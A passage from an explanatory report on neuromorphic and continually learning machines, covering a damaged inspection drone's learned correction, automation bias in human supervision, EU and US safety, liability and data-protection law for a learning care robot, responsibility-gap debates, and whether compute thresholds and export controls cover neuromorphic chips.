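$\theta$ is the lasting tilt, $K_p$ is how hard the controller pushes for each degree of error, $d$ is the effect of the damage, and $c$ is the learned correction. The table applies to damage that would cause a 20-degree tilt without correction, and to motors strong enough to supply the correction.

| Situation | Learning continues | Learning frozen | Weights rolled back |
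|---|---|---|---|
| Correction complete, damage unchanged | 0° | 0° | 20° |
| Correction only half complete | 0° after more learning | 10° | 20° |
| Damage grows by half after the correction is complete | 0° after more learning | 10° | 30° |
| A technician replaces the rotor | 0° after more learning | 20° the other way | 0° |

Freezing or rolling back the learning can therefore make the drone less safe. A free-flying drone that suddenly tilted by 20 degrees would accelerate sideways at about 3.6 metres per second squared. If nothing corrected the tilt, the drone would move 1.8 metres in the first second, which could be enough to hit the turbine.

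If the operator locked the learning before the flight, the drone would be limited to what its fixed controller could do. An automatic lock based on the weight-change ratio might do more harm, because rapid compensation for damage looks the same as tampering. If the automatic lock stopped the learning halfway, or a learning licence expired at that point, the drone would keep a tilt of 10 degrees.

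The drone would keep leaning until the shadow copy took over, and by then the copy would probably have learned too large a correction. The drone could instead climb away from the turbine and try the copy's correction in small steps, with the monitor ready to intervene. The log would show the technician when the correction began and how large it became, but it would not help during the flight.

The monitor could also be wrong, because engineers chose its limits for an undamaged drone. Suppose the damage halves the drone's braking from 4 to 2 metres per second squared. At 7.4 metres per second, the drone now needs about 15 metres to stop. If the monitor still allowed that speed 8 metres from the turbine, the drone would hit it at about 5 metres per second. The safe speed at that distance is now 5.4 metres per second.

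Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when a real system differs significantly from its model. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, make the same criticism of earlier backup designs that assume the simple controller is always safe. Their safe controller updates its plan while the robot moves and intervenes early enough to allow for delays. It still relies on a physical model, so a damaged rotor could make that model inaccurate too. Hobbs and colleagues note that some monitors repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation, which makes a change in the model easier to handle. The drone could measure its weaker braking in open air and use the new figure in the simulation.

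The drone's safest course is probably to keep learning up to a limit the operator approved beforehand, move away from the turbine, slow down and return early. The backup controller needs its own verified way to fly with a weak rotor, because relying on the learned correction would make it dependent on the learning. Once the drone has landed, the technician should lock the learning, replace the rotor and only then restore the old weights. Each checkpoint should therefore record the condition of the machine as well as its software.

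### How well do people supervise?

A person who has time to review a change may still approve it too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked volunteers to monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid missed a problem, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without the aid, although the instruments showed both groups the correct information.

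People also pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers several flight tasks while an automatic system watched the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. They did much better when watching the system was their only task. A company that asks one employee to approve learning reports from hundreds of robots, nearly all of them harmless, should expect that employee to miss some of the dangerous ones. It could measure how often this happens by occasionally adding a report it knows to be bad.

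An attentive operator can still make mistakes if the machine has changed. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues let people learn from experience when to trust an AI's advice, then updated the AI. A more accurate version could make the team perform worse if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the old one. A robot that learns in use might cause this problem every day, without its operator being told that it has changed.

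The problem is more immediate when a person and a learning controller fly the same aircraft. NASA tested a neural network that adjusted the flight controls of an F-15. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe tests in which engineers simulated a stuck stabilator, one of the moving surfaces at the tail. In a summary of the research, Bosworth reports that the network's weights generally changed in the right direction. But its adaptation to the stuck surface made the aircraft prone to oscillations caused by the pilot's corrections, and Bosworth notes that the pilot's adaptation interacted with the system's.

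A plausible explanation is that the pilot and the network both corrected the same error. If an aircraft responds weakly, the pilot learns to pull harder while the network learns to amplify the pilot's commands. The aircraft then responds too strongly, and the pilot has to correct in the opposite direction. The network ran on conventional hardware, so this risk comes from the learning, not the type of chip.

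When the inspection drone regains contact, its operator may still expect it to brake normally. The operator needs to know that the drone has a damaged rotor, needs about twice the usual distance to stop and should stay below 5.4 metres per second near the turbine. A message that 4% of its weights have changed would be of little use. The drone should also keep its correction steady while the operator takes over, unless the damage is getting worse, so that they are not both adapting at once.

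## How do safety and liability laws treat a machine that changes after approval?

A manufacturer that builds in a learning lock, a monitor and a way to restore old weights still has to comply with safety law before selling the machine, and with liability law if the machine injures someone. Safety law mostly works by checking a design before sale, but European legislators have also written rules for machines that keep learning afterwards.

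Three EU laws matter most. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the safety of machines. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines when manufacturers must compensate people injured by their products. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

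| Rules | Start date, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk duties for sensitive uses, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Extra AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

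The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the liability date. Products already on the market by then stay under the older 1985 directive.

### Which law covers a care robot?

Suppose a company sells a robot that holds an older person's forearm while they stand up. Its factory grip is 40 newtons, about the weight of a 4-kilogram bag. The company's tests show that the forearm can slip free below 30 newtons and may bruise above 60. A neuromorphic chip in the robot learns how the owner moves and adjusts the grip to match. The legal questions would be the same with an ordinary processor, because none of the laws in this section depends on the type of chip.

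Which laws apply depends on what the company says the robot is for. If it claims that the robot compensates for a disability, the robot is a medical device. If it sells the robot as a general helper, the Machinery Regulation probably applies. That regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under separate electrical or radio rules, but it does not define "household appliance", so a company might try to use the exclusion.

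The choice matters more now that the Omnibus has taken machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime but left medical devices in it. A medical robot falls under that regime if it needs a third-party assessment and its AI is either the product itself or a safety component. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only comfort or convenience, but AI whose failure would endanger someone's health still counts.

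The company would find it hard to argue that the learned grip is only a matter of comfort, because a robot that holds too loosely can drop its owner. A fixed limiter that capped the grip at 60 newtons would prevent bruises, but the owner could still fall.

### Changes planned in advance

Under the AI Act, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the manufacturer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

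The manufacturer cannot list every weight the chip might learn, so in practice it has to describe limits on the robot's behaviour and show that the robot remains safe anywhere within them. If the care robot's documentation covers grips from 30 to 60 newtons, the exception might work as follows.

| What the robot learns | Probable result |
|---|---|
| To grip with 34 newtons | Planned change, so no new assessment |
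| To grip with 25 newtons | Unplanned and unsafe, so the company must correct it or seek a new assessment |
| To lift the owner out of bed | New purpose, so a new assessment |
| To grip with 40 newtons but let go half a second earlier | Depends on whether the documentation also covers timing |

The early release is the most awkward case. A company may carefully limit the behaviour it expects to change but overlook another behaviour that the same weights affect.

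The company, which the Act calls the provider, has the duty to reassess. If a care agency substantially modifies the robot, or gives it a new high-risk purpose, the agency becomes the provider. The Omnibus then requires the original company to tell the agency about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. But the owner's everyday use may also change the robot without anyone deciding to modify it, so the company must look for such changes through the post-market monitoring the Act requires. If the robot works offline, this probably means reading its memory at service visits.

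### What the AI Act requires of the learning itself

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. Suppose the owner tenses their arm when the grip feels insecure, but the robot responds as if it were holding too tightly and loosens its grip. The owner then tenses more, and the robot loosens its grip again. The company would have to anticipate this and, for example, check arm tension against a slip sensor.

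Article 10 is harder to apply. It requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which seems to include what the robot learns from at home. The company cannot check data from the home before sale, because it does not exist yet, but it can restrict what the robot learns from, for instance by rejecting any example recorded while a sensor is faulty.

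The duty to keep technical documentation is in Article 11, not Article 13, which Kashif and colleagues cite for it. Article 13 covers the instructions the provider gives to the organisation using the system. For a learning robot, the provider must describe the planned changes in detail in the documentation and tell the user about them in the instructions. The Omnibus lets companies with fewer than 750 employees, within certain financial limits, use a simplified form for the documentation. This could help many developers of neuromorphic products, but it does not reduce what they have to prove about safety.

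Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. A care agency would have to assign trained staff to do this, but a private owner would not, because the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. The company therefore has to design the controls for someone who may be frail, untrained and holding on to the robot at the time.

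The Omnibus also added a list of codes for the "notified bodies" that carry out third-party assessments, so that each body applies to assess only the kinds of AI it is competent to assess. One code covers AI systems "that learn from their environment". Assessors will therefore need some expertise in learning systems, though the code does not include a method for testing such systems.

### Robots that reach the market early

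A company can avoid the high-risk duties for years if it sells the first unit of a model before those duties start to apply. Under the Omnibus, later units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include a robot made for public care homes, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

It is unclear whether learning can end this exemption. Orrick says a substantial modification would end it, which could include an unplanned change that the robot learned. But the regulation refers to "significant changes in their designs". A robot's weights can change completely while its circuits and learning rule stay the same, so a company could argue that the design has not changed. If that argument succeeded, a company that began selling a medical care robot in July 2028 could keep selling the same model throughout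 the 2030s without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, though it would still have to follow medical-device law.

### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation has a separate category for parts with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists them among the few kinds of machinery that a third party must always assess, alongside vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. According to the regulation's recitals, their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and reliance on data could make harm more likely and more severe.

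It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that learned during development and is now frozen. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company that would gain business from a wide interpretation, favours one based on what the technology can do, not only on when it learns. This could bring many frozen networks into the category. The recitals exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition because it cannot learn, but perhaps not the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. The narrower interpretation fits the wording better, but a company that uses a chip such as Akida with its learning switched off would be safer getting an assessor's opinion before relying on it.

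The care robot's learned grip clearly evolves, so the European Union's requirements for such machines apply. The company must prevent any learned change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, it must also tell people, in terms they understand, what it is about to do and why. A message such as "I am going to hold your arm because you are standing up" would probably be enough, without an explanation of the network's spikes.

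This regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. An unplanned change counts only if it adds a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine therefore needs new guards, protective devices, or measures for stability or strength. If the care robot learns to grip with only 25 newtons, the risk increases, but the change may not count because the remedy is to correct the learning. The rules also require the person who modifies the machine to reassess it, but there is no such person when the machine modifies itself.

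The company therefore has to do most of its safety work before it sells the robot. It must assess the hazards it can foresee from how the robot's behaviour is intended to evolve. If the robot still learns an unsafe grip, it fails to meet the safety requirements whether or not the change was substantial, and the authorities can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it.

The Omnibus requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's main technical requirements to machinery law, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this as moving the protection rather than removing it. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, expects manufacturers to need one assessment instead of two, but warns that the effect depends on what the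 Commission writes. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 43(4), the AI Act's exception for planned learning. This may make little difference, because the machinery definition already excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

### What the robot must record

| Law | Record | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications | Six months |
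| Machinery Regulation | Data on the safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems | One year |
| Machinery Regulation | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years |

These records would not always explain an injury. Suppose the robot's grip weakens to 25 newtons in its first month, but the owner does not stumble until month 14. By then, the company may have deleted the data from the first month. The five-year rule may not help, because it covers uploaded software, and the chip changed its weights without an upload.

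The machinery logs are also kept "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so a manufacturer might argue that an injured owner cannot use them. That argument may fail, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence under the Product Liability Directive, but the Machinery Regulation does not settle the matter.

A careful company would keep more than the minimum. If the robot's learned weights took up 384 kilobytes, as the Loihi 2 object learner's do, daily copies for ten years would need only 1.4 gigabytes. An investigator could use them to find the day the grip became unsafe, though not necessarily the experience that caused it.

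### Change plans for American medical devices

United States law would probably treat the care robot as a medical device if the company sold it to help people with disabilities. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a device, it can also approve future changes to it through a predetermined change control plan. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

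In the plan, the manufacturer first describes each change it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

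The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between patients. A care robot that learns its owner's preferred grip is therefore possible in principle. But the protocol best suits a company that can test each new version before patients use it, and on-chip updates come too fast for that. A company could instead test the learning rule across many simulated owners and limit the robot to a fixed range of grips. It could also let a shadow copy learn during the day and test it overnight before putting it in control.

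The American and European approaches both let a manufacturer obtain approval for a planned range of changes, and both leave the manufacturer to prove that everything in the range is safe.

### Why learning in flight is harder to approve

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not learning in operation. A company can still seek approval for an aircraft that learns in flight, but it has no agreed method to follow and would have to work one out with the agency, perhaps around a runtime monitor that does not learn.

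The Omnibus may eventually change this. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's technical requirements, including those on feedback loops in systems that keep learning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* calls this a narrow correction that extends an existing duty to more parts of aviation law. It leaves aviation authorities in charge and does not require them to approve learning in flight.

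The operator of a small inspection drone often needs an authorisation for the flight and its risks, rather than the full aircraft certificate required for an airliner. A national authority might therefore allow a drone with a learning controller to fly over an empty sea but not over a town.

### Who pays if the robot injures its owner?

When the owner stumbles in month 14, their arm slips out of the robot's weakened grip, and they fall and break a hip. Under the Product Liability Directive, the owner must prove the injury, a defect in the robot and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In assessing this, courts must take into account the product's ability to learn after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able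 to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

The company's most obvious defence is that the robot was safe when sold, since manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose later. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including machine-learning algorithms. Any argument that the company lost control of a robot because it never connects to the internet seems weak, because the company supplied the learning algorithm, and software supplied by a manufacturer counts as within its control.

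A warning in the manual would not protect the company from liability either, since a warning cannot make a defective product safe. The company could argue that the owner caused the problem by repeatedly pulling away from the robot, and a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. But companies have to expect some misuse, including lapses of concentration, and this company should have expected an older person to pull away from an uncomfortable grip.

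Proof may be harder because the records from the first month are gone. If the company had never fitted a log that the law required, the court would presume that the robot was defective. But the company kept the data for the required year before deleting it, so this presumption probably does not apply. The owner can instead argue that the case is too complex to prove in the usual way. If the court agrees, the owner has to show only that a defect was likely and that it was a likely cause of the fall, without having to explain how the network works.

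The directive also lets a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This works well for a batch of faulty brakes, but two care robots of the same model may have learned different grips, so a dangerous grip in one is weak evidence that the other's grip is dangerous. However, the robots share a learning rule. If that rule lets the grip fall below 30 newtons, every robot in the series has the same defect, including those that have not yet learned anything dangerous.

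If the chip was faulty, for example because its analogue weights drifted, the owner can seek compensation from both the chip's maker and the robot company. Each is liable for the full damage, so the owner does not have to work out how much of it was caused by the circuit and how much by the learning.

Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market. According to the recitals, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly on the market when it changes. A robot sold in 2027 that learned a substantially different behaviour in 2033 might therefore expose its manufacturer to claims until 2043. The parties would have to establish when the change happened, which is another reason to keep dated copies of the weights.

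The company's best defence may be to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the robot was within the company's control. This defence should fail for the weakened grip, because engineers already know that learning systems can drift, and a simple test would detect a grip of 25 newtons. It would be stronger if the robot did something dangerous only after a rare sequence of experiences that no known test would reveal. Courts would then have to reconcile the defence with the recital that holds manufacturers responsible for unexpected behaviour.

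### A visitor who asks the robot to forget

Suppose a friend with a tremor visits the owner and leans on the robot, which learns from the friend's arm movements. The friend never agreed to this and later asks for the data to be erased. That request depends mainly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the AI Act and the Omnibus leave in force.

Processing without consent can still be lawful, because the GDPR allows other grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests. But a tremor can reveal Parkinson's disease, and the rules for health data are stricter. An organisation generally needs explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions. If it has neither, the visitor can demand erasure, and the organisation normally has to respond within a month.

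The visitor first has to find someone who is responsible for the data. A care agency that provides the robot would be, and so would the company if it collected the data for its own purposes. The owner is probably exempt, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities. The company may not be responsible either if the robot works offline and the company never receives the data. Keeping data on the device, which usually protects privacy, could then leave the visitor with nobody to ask.

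The weights must also count as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A robot that learned from a few people might not pass this test, since networks that learn from few examples tend to reveal more about those examples.

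How easily an engineer can erase the visitor's effect on the robot depends on how the robot learns. If it stores each experience in its own neuron, as the Loihi 2 object learner does, the engineer can use a dated log to find and delete the neurons added during the visit. Without a log, the visitor might have to lean on the robot again, with learning switched off, so that the engineer could see which neurons respond.

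A network that keeps adjusting shared weights has no such neuron to delete. Suppose each new experience moves the weights 5% of the way towards itself. The visitor's single example then makes up 5% of the result at first, and after 60 further examples it makes up

$$0.05 \times 0.95^{60} \approx 0.0023,$$

or 0.23%. The trace fades without ever quite reaching zero. At some point it may become too faint to identify the visitor, but the company would need evidence for this, such as a test in which known extraction attacks do no better than guessing.

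Completely erasing the visitor's data would mean rolling the robot back to before the visit, which would also erase everything it has learned since. The company could replay the owner's later sessions without the visitor's data, but only if it had kept recordings of them, and keeping those recordings creates a larger privacy problem than the original one. The engineer would also have to check that the old values could no longer be recovered from the chip's memory.

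The visitor's data may also be in backup copies and safety logs. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse erasure where another law requires it to keep the data, so the company could keep the machinery log for the required year. It would need a separate reason to keep the visitor's data in voluntary backups. Erasure on a chip is practical if the designer kept each person's contribution separate from the start, but much harder to add later.

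If the company refuses, the visitor can complain to a privacy regulator or claim compensation under the GDPR. A privacy violation alone does not make a manufacturer liable under the Product Liability Directive.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Even if the owner receives compensation for the broken hip, it may be unclear whether anyone deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias started from the usual view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will learn, and its operators cannot control everything it does. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of its actions, so society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for part of what they do.

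The argument depends on how specific a person's knowledge must be for them to be held responsible. The care robot's designers could not have known that this robot would reach 25 newtons in its first month, but they could easily have known that a robot with no lower limit might hold someone too loosely. If this general knowledge is enough, they are to blame for leaving out the limit, and this case has no responsibility gap.

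In *Learning Robots and Human Responsibility* (2006), Marino and Tamburrini replied that Matthias had conflated moral responsibility with legal liability. A society can decide who should pay for the damage without first finding someone who controlled the machine. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argued that the technology does not make a responsibility gap inevitable, because people choose how to design machines and which duties to assign, and a gap arises only when they make these arrangements badly.

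In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that there is a special gap. He pointed out that people hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding an explanation or requiring someone to do better, and that these remain available when a machine causes harm. The company can explain how it tested the robot and can change the design, even if it did nothing wrong. This reply is useful, but it partly redefines the problem. Matthias was asking whether anyone deserves blame, and a company that explains an accident may not deserve any.

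*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) took a middle position by dividing the problem into four. There may be nobody to blame, nobody able to explain the harm, no public body able to account for its decisions, and nobody who feels a duty to prevent harm. A single remedy is unlikely to deal with all four. Logs, for instance, help explain a harm but do not make anyone more deserving of blame.

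Under liability without fault, the owner of the care robot can recover the cost of the injury even if every engineer behaved reasonably, and the company has a financial reason to prevent further falls. But John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that this may not satisfy people who want to see a wrongdoer punished. Some may look for a scapegoat, such as a technician who had little to do with the accident.

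The directive also does not make manufacturers pay for every injury. The owner must still establish a defect, so nobody may have to pay if the robot held on as safely as anyone could expect and the owner fell anyway. Even if the product was defective, the defence based on scientific knowledge can excuse the manufacturer when the defect was impossible to discover, which is close to the situation that worried Matthias. EU countries may remove this defence under certain conditions, and doing so for machines that learn would close most of the remaining gap in compensation.

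### Missing rules, or rules that are hard to satisfy?

Kashif and colleagues argue that learning after sale removes the legal distinction between developing a system and using it. European law mostly deals with this already. It makes an exception for planned learning, requires assessment of self-evolving safety parts and imposes liability for what a product learns. The remaining gaps are narrower. EASA's guidance does not cover learning in operation, no rule clearly requires a permanent record of learned weights, and if a privately owned robot works offline, a visitor may have nobody to ask to erase their data.

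The larger difficulty is that a manufacturer has to prove before sale that whatever the machine may learn will be safe, and engineers can currently do this only for small networks or tightly limited changes. Many manufacturers will probably freeze the weights instead, and some useful products may never reach the market. The care robot is one of the easier cases, because its manufacturer can confine the learning to how hard it grips. A fixed and verified controller could keep the grip between 30 and 60 newtons and prevent the robot from letting go while the owner is standing. The network could then choose any grip within those limits, and the manufacturer would have to prove that the limits are safe, not that every possible set of weights is.

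## Do compute thresholds and export controls cover neuromorphic chips?

The laws that would cover a care robot apply because of what the robot does, whereas compute thresholds and US export controls depend on amounts of computing. Compute thresholds are based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the export controls are based on how many a chip can perform each second. Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic systems can fall outside both.

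### What a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the total number of operations used to train a model. Kashif and colleagues expand the usual unit, FLOPs, as floating-point operations "per second", but the legal figures are totals. Training compute would be the same whether one processor performing $10^{15}$ operations per second took 317 years to reach $10^{25}$ operations or 10,000 such processors took under 12 days.

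The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. Compute is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

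Kashif and colleagues also cite two American rules that the government has since abandoned. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security also issued the AI Diffusion rule, which extended export controls on advanced chips and the most advanced AI models. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

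The formal repeal seems incomplete. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, checked its copy on August 26, 2026, and the text still included instructions for exporters on how to apply for countries with a chip allocation. The $10^{26}$ figure also remains in law after the end of the executive order, because California adopted it in a frontier AI law in September 2025.

### Testing the NorthPole example

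Kashif and colleagues argue that an event-driven chip computes only when spikes arrive, so a capable system could use too few operations to reach a compute threshold. Their main evidence is a language model with 3 billion weights running on 16 IBM NorthPole cards. The cards produced 28,356 tokens (words or parts of words) per second at 672 watts, or about 42 tokens per second per watt. An Nvidia H100 produced 406 tokens per second at 700 watts, or 0.58 per watt, which makes the NorthPole system about 73 times as energy-efficient.

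NorthPole is a poor example of a neuromorphic chip because it neither spikes nor learns. Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware* quotes IBM as saying that the chip's program never branches according to the data. *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Akopyan, 2024) lists "stall-free, deterministic control" among its design principles. The chip therefore runs a fixed schedule of operations, even when little is happening in its input. Its lead designer, Modha (2025), calls it an "AI Accelerator" in *PNAS* and says that neuroscience was not the main influence on his team.

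Kashif and colleagues also use counts of "synaptic events" to estimate that NorthPole needed about a hundredth as many operations as the H100, but NorthPole has no synaptic events. Generating a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, so this model needs about 6 billion operations per token on either chip. NorthPole saves energy by keeping the weights beside the arithmetic circuits.

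The energy saving depends on how many users each chip serves at once. A graphics processor has to fetch the weights from separate memory at every step, and one fetch can supply many users. The H100 in the headline comparison served a single user, while the NorthPole system served 28. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) also measured larger groups of users, including on the L4, a smaller Nvidia processor.

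| Hardware | Users at once | Milliseconds per token for each user | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's energy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 9 times |
| L4 | 64 | 46.34 | 19.18 | 2.2 times |
| NorthPole | 28 | 0.99 | 42.19 | |

The 73-fold figure applies to a customer who wants the fastest response an H100 can give. A customer who wants more text per unit of electricity would serve many users at once. NorthPole's advantage would then be much smaller, although its responses would still arrive sooner.

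Even these figures probably overstate NorthPole's efficiency relative to graphics processors. Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure how much power the graphics processors drew with different numbers of users, so they used one fixed figure for each processor. They acknowledge that this may understate the processors' efficiency. The NorthPole figure also leaves out the power used by the server that holds the cards. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system of 288 cards. The cards typically drew less than 55 watts each, or under 16 kilowatts together, while the whole system used 30 kilowatts.

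For a compute threshold, none of this matters, because the comparison measures the energy of running a finished model. IBM trained the model beforehand, using 16-bit arithmetic and a trillion tokens of computer code. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token:

$$6 \times (3\times10^{9}) \times 10^{12} = 1.8\times10^{22}.$$

IBM then retrained the model on 8.5 billion more tokens to adapt it to 4-bit arithmetic, which added less than 1% to the training compute. The total is about 1/550 of the EU threshold because the model is small, and it would be the same if the model ran only on an H100. A model that took $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train would still be over the threshold after its owner moved it to NorthPole.

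### Converting spikes to operations

A fairer test would use a chip that can train. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* lists Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS-2 as supporting both gradient-based training and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Regulators would need a way to convert the activity of such chips into an equivalent number of ordinary operations.

Each spike that arrives at a neuron, called a synaptic event, requires one addition, as in the equation *TrueHappiness* (2016) gives for IBM's TrueNorth chip. An ordinary processor would usually also multiply the input by the weight, so counting each event as two operations is a reasonable conversion.

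Suppose a small robot controller has 1,000 neurons and 100,000 connections, and each neuron fires 20 times a second. Allow two operations for each synaptic event and a generous 20 for the learning rule. Each neuron also updates its membrane potential 1,000 times a second, at five operations each time. The controller then performs

$$100{,}000\times20\times(2+20) + 1{,}000\times1{,}000\times5 = 4.9\times10^{7}$$

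operations per second, or about $1.5\times10^{15}$ in a year of continuous use. At that rate it would take 6.5 billion years to reach the EU threshold. If a manufacturer sold a million of these robots and somehow combined everything they learned into one model, the fleet would still need about 6,500 years.

The result does not depend on the exact assumptions. TrueNorth's peak rate is 58 billion synaptic events per second, according to *A New Learning Method for Inference Accuracy, Core Occupation, and Performance Co-optimization* (2016). TrueNorth cannot learn, but a chip that learned from every event at that rate would need about 250,000 years.

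### Were small learning machines ever the target?

Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems. This is correct for small learning machines, but legislators did not write the thresholds for them. The EU threshold applies to general-purpose models, and a robot controller trained on a graphics processor would be just as far below it.

The argument would be stronger for a large general-purpose system that learned much more from each operation than today's models do. The human brain suggests that such a system is possible. If each of its roughly 100 trillion synapses carries one signal per second, the total over 30 years is about $10^{23}$ signals. At 22 operations per signal, that is about $2\times10^{24}$ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore match an adult's abilities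 without reaching the threshold. But the advantage would come from the learning method, and training with the same method on a graphics processor would also stay below the threshold.

No such system seems close. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* describes training large spiking networks to competitive accuracy as an open research problem. The Chinese system Darwin Monkey, one of the largest neuromorphic computers, has over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). If every synapse carried ten spikes a second and updated its weight after each one, the machine would take about 14,000 years to perform $10^{25}$ operations.

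The wording of the AI Act leaves two gaps that could matter for a future large model. The Act counts floating-point operations, but Loihi 2 uses integers, so a strict reading would count its training as zero. The Act also doesn't define how many operations a synaptic event counts as. The EU could close these gaps by counting "integer or floating-point operations", as the revoked American order did, and setting a standard value for each synaptic event.

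The other gap is learning during use. One of the Act's recitals describes the compute total as covering work done to improve a model "prior to deployment". A general-purpose model that kept learning after release could therefore become much more capable without adding to its total, whatever hardware it ran on.

### How US export controls measure a chip

Export controls restrict who can buy the hardware. The United States began its current series of chip controls in October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips, those "exceeding specified performance thresholds" in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). It replaced the original measure of performance a year later in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The newer measure is total processing performance:

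$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b.$$

$M$ is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and $b$ is the number of bits in the values it multiplies. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Under the 2023 rule, the strictest controls apply to data-centre chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the score is also at least 5.92 per square millimetre of chip. The second threshold makes it harder to replace one large restricted chip with several small, dense ones. An H100 scores about 15,800.

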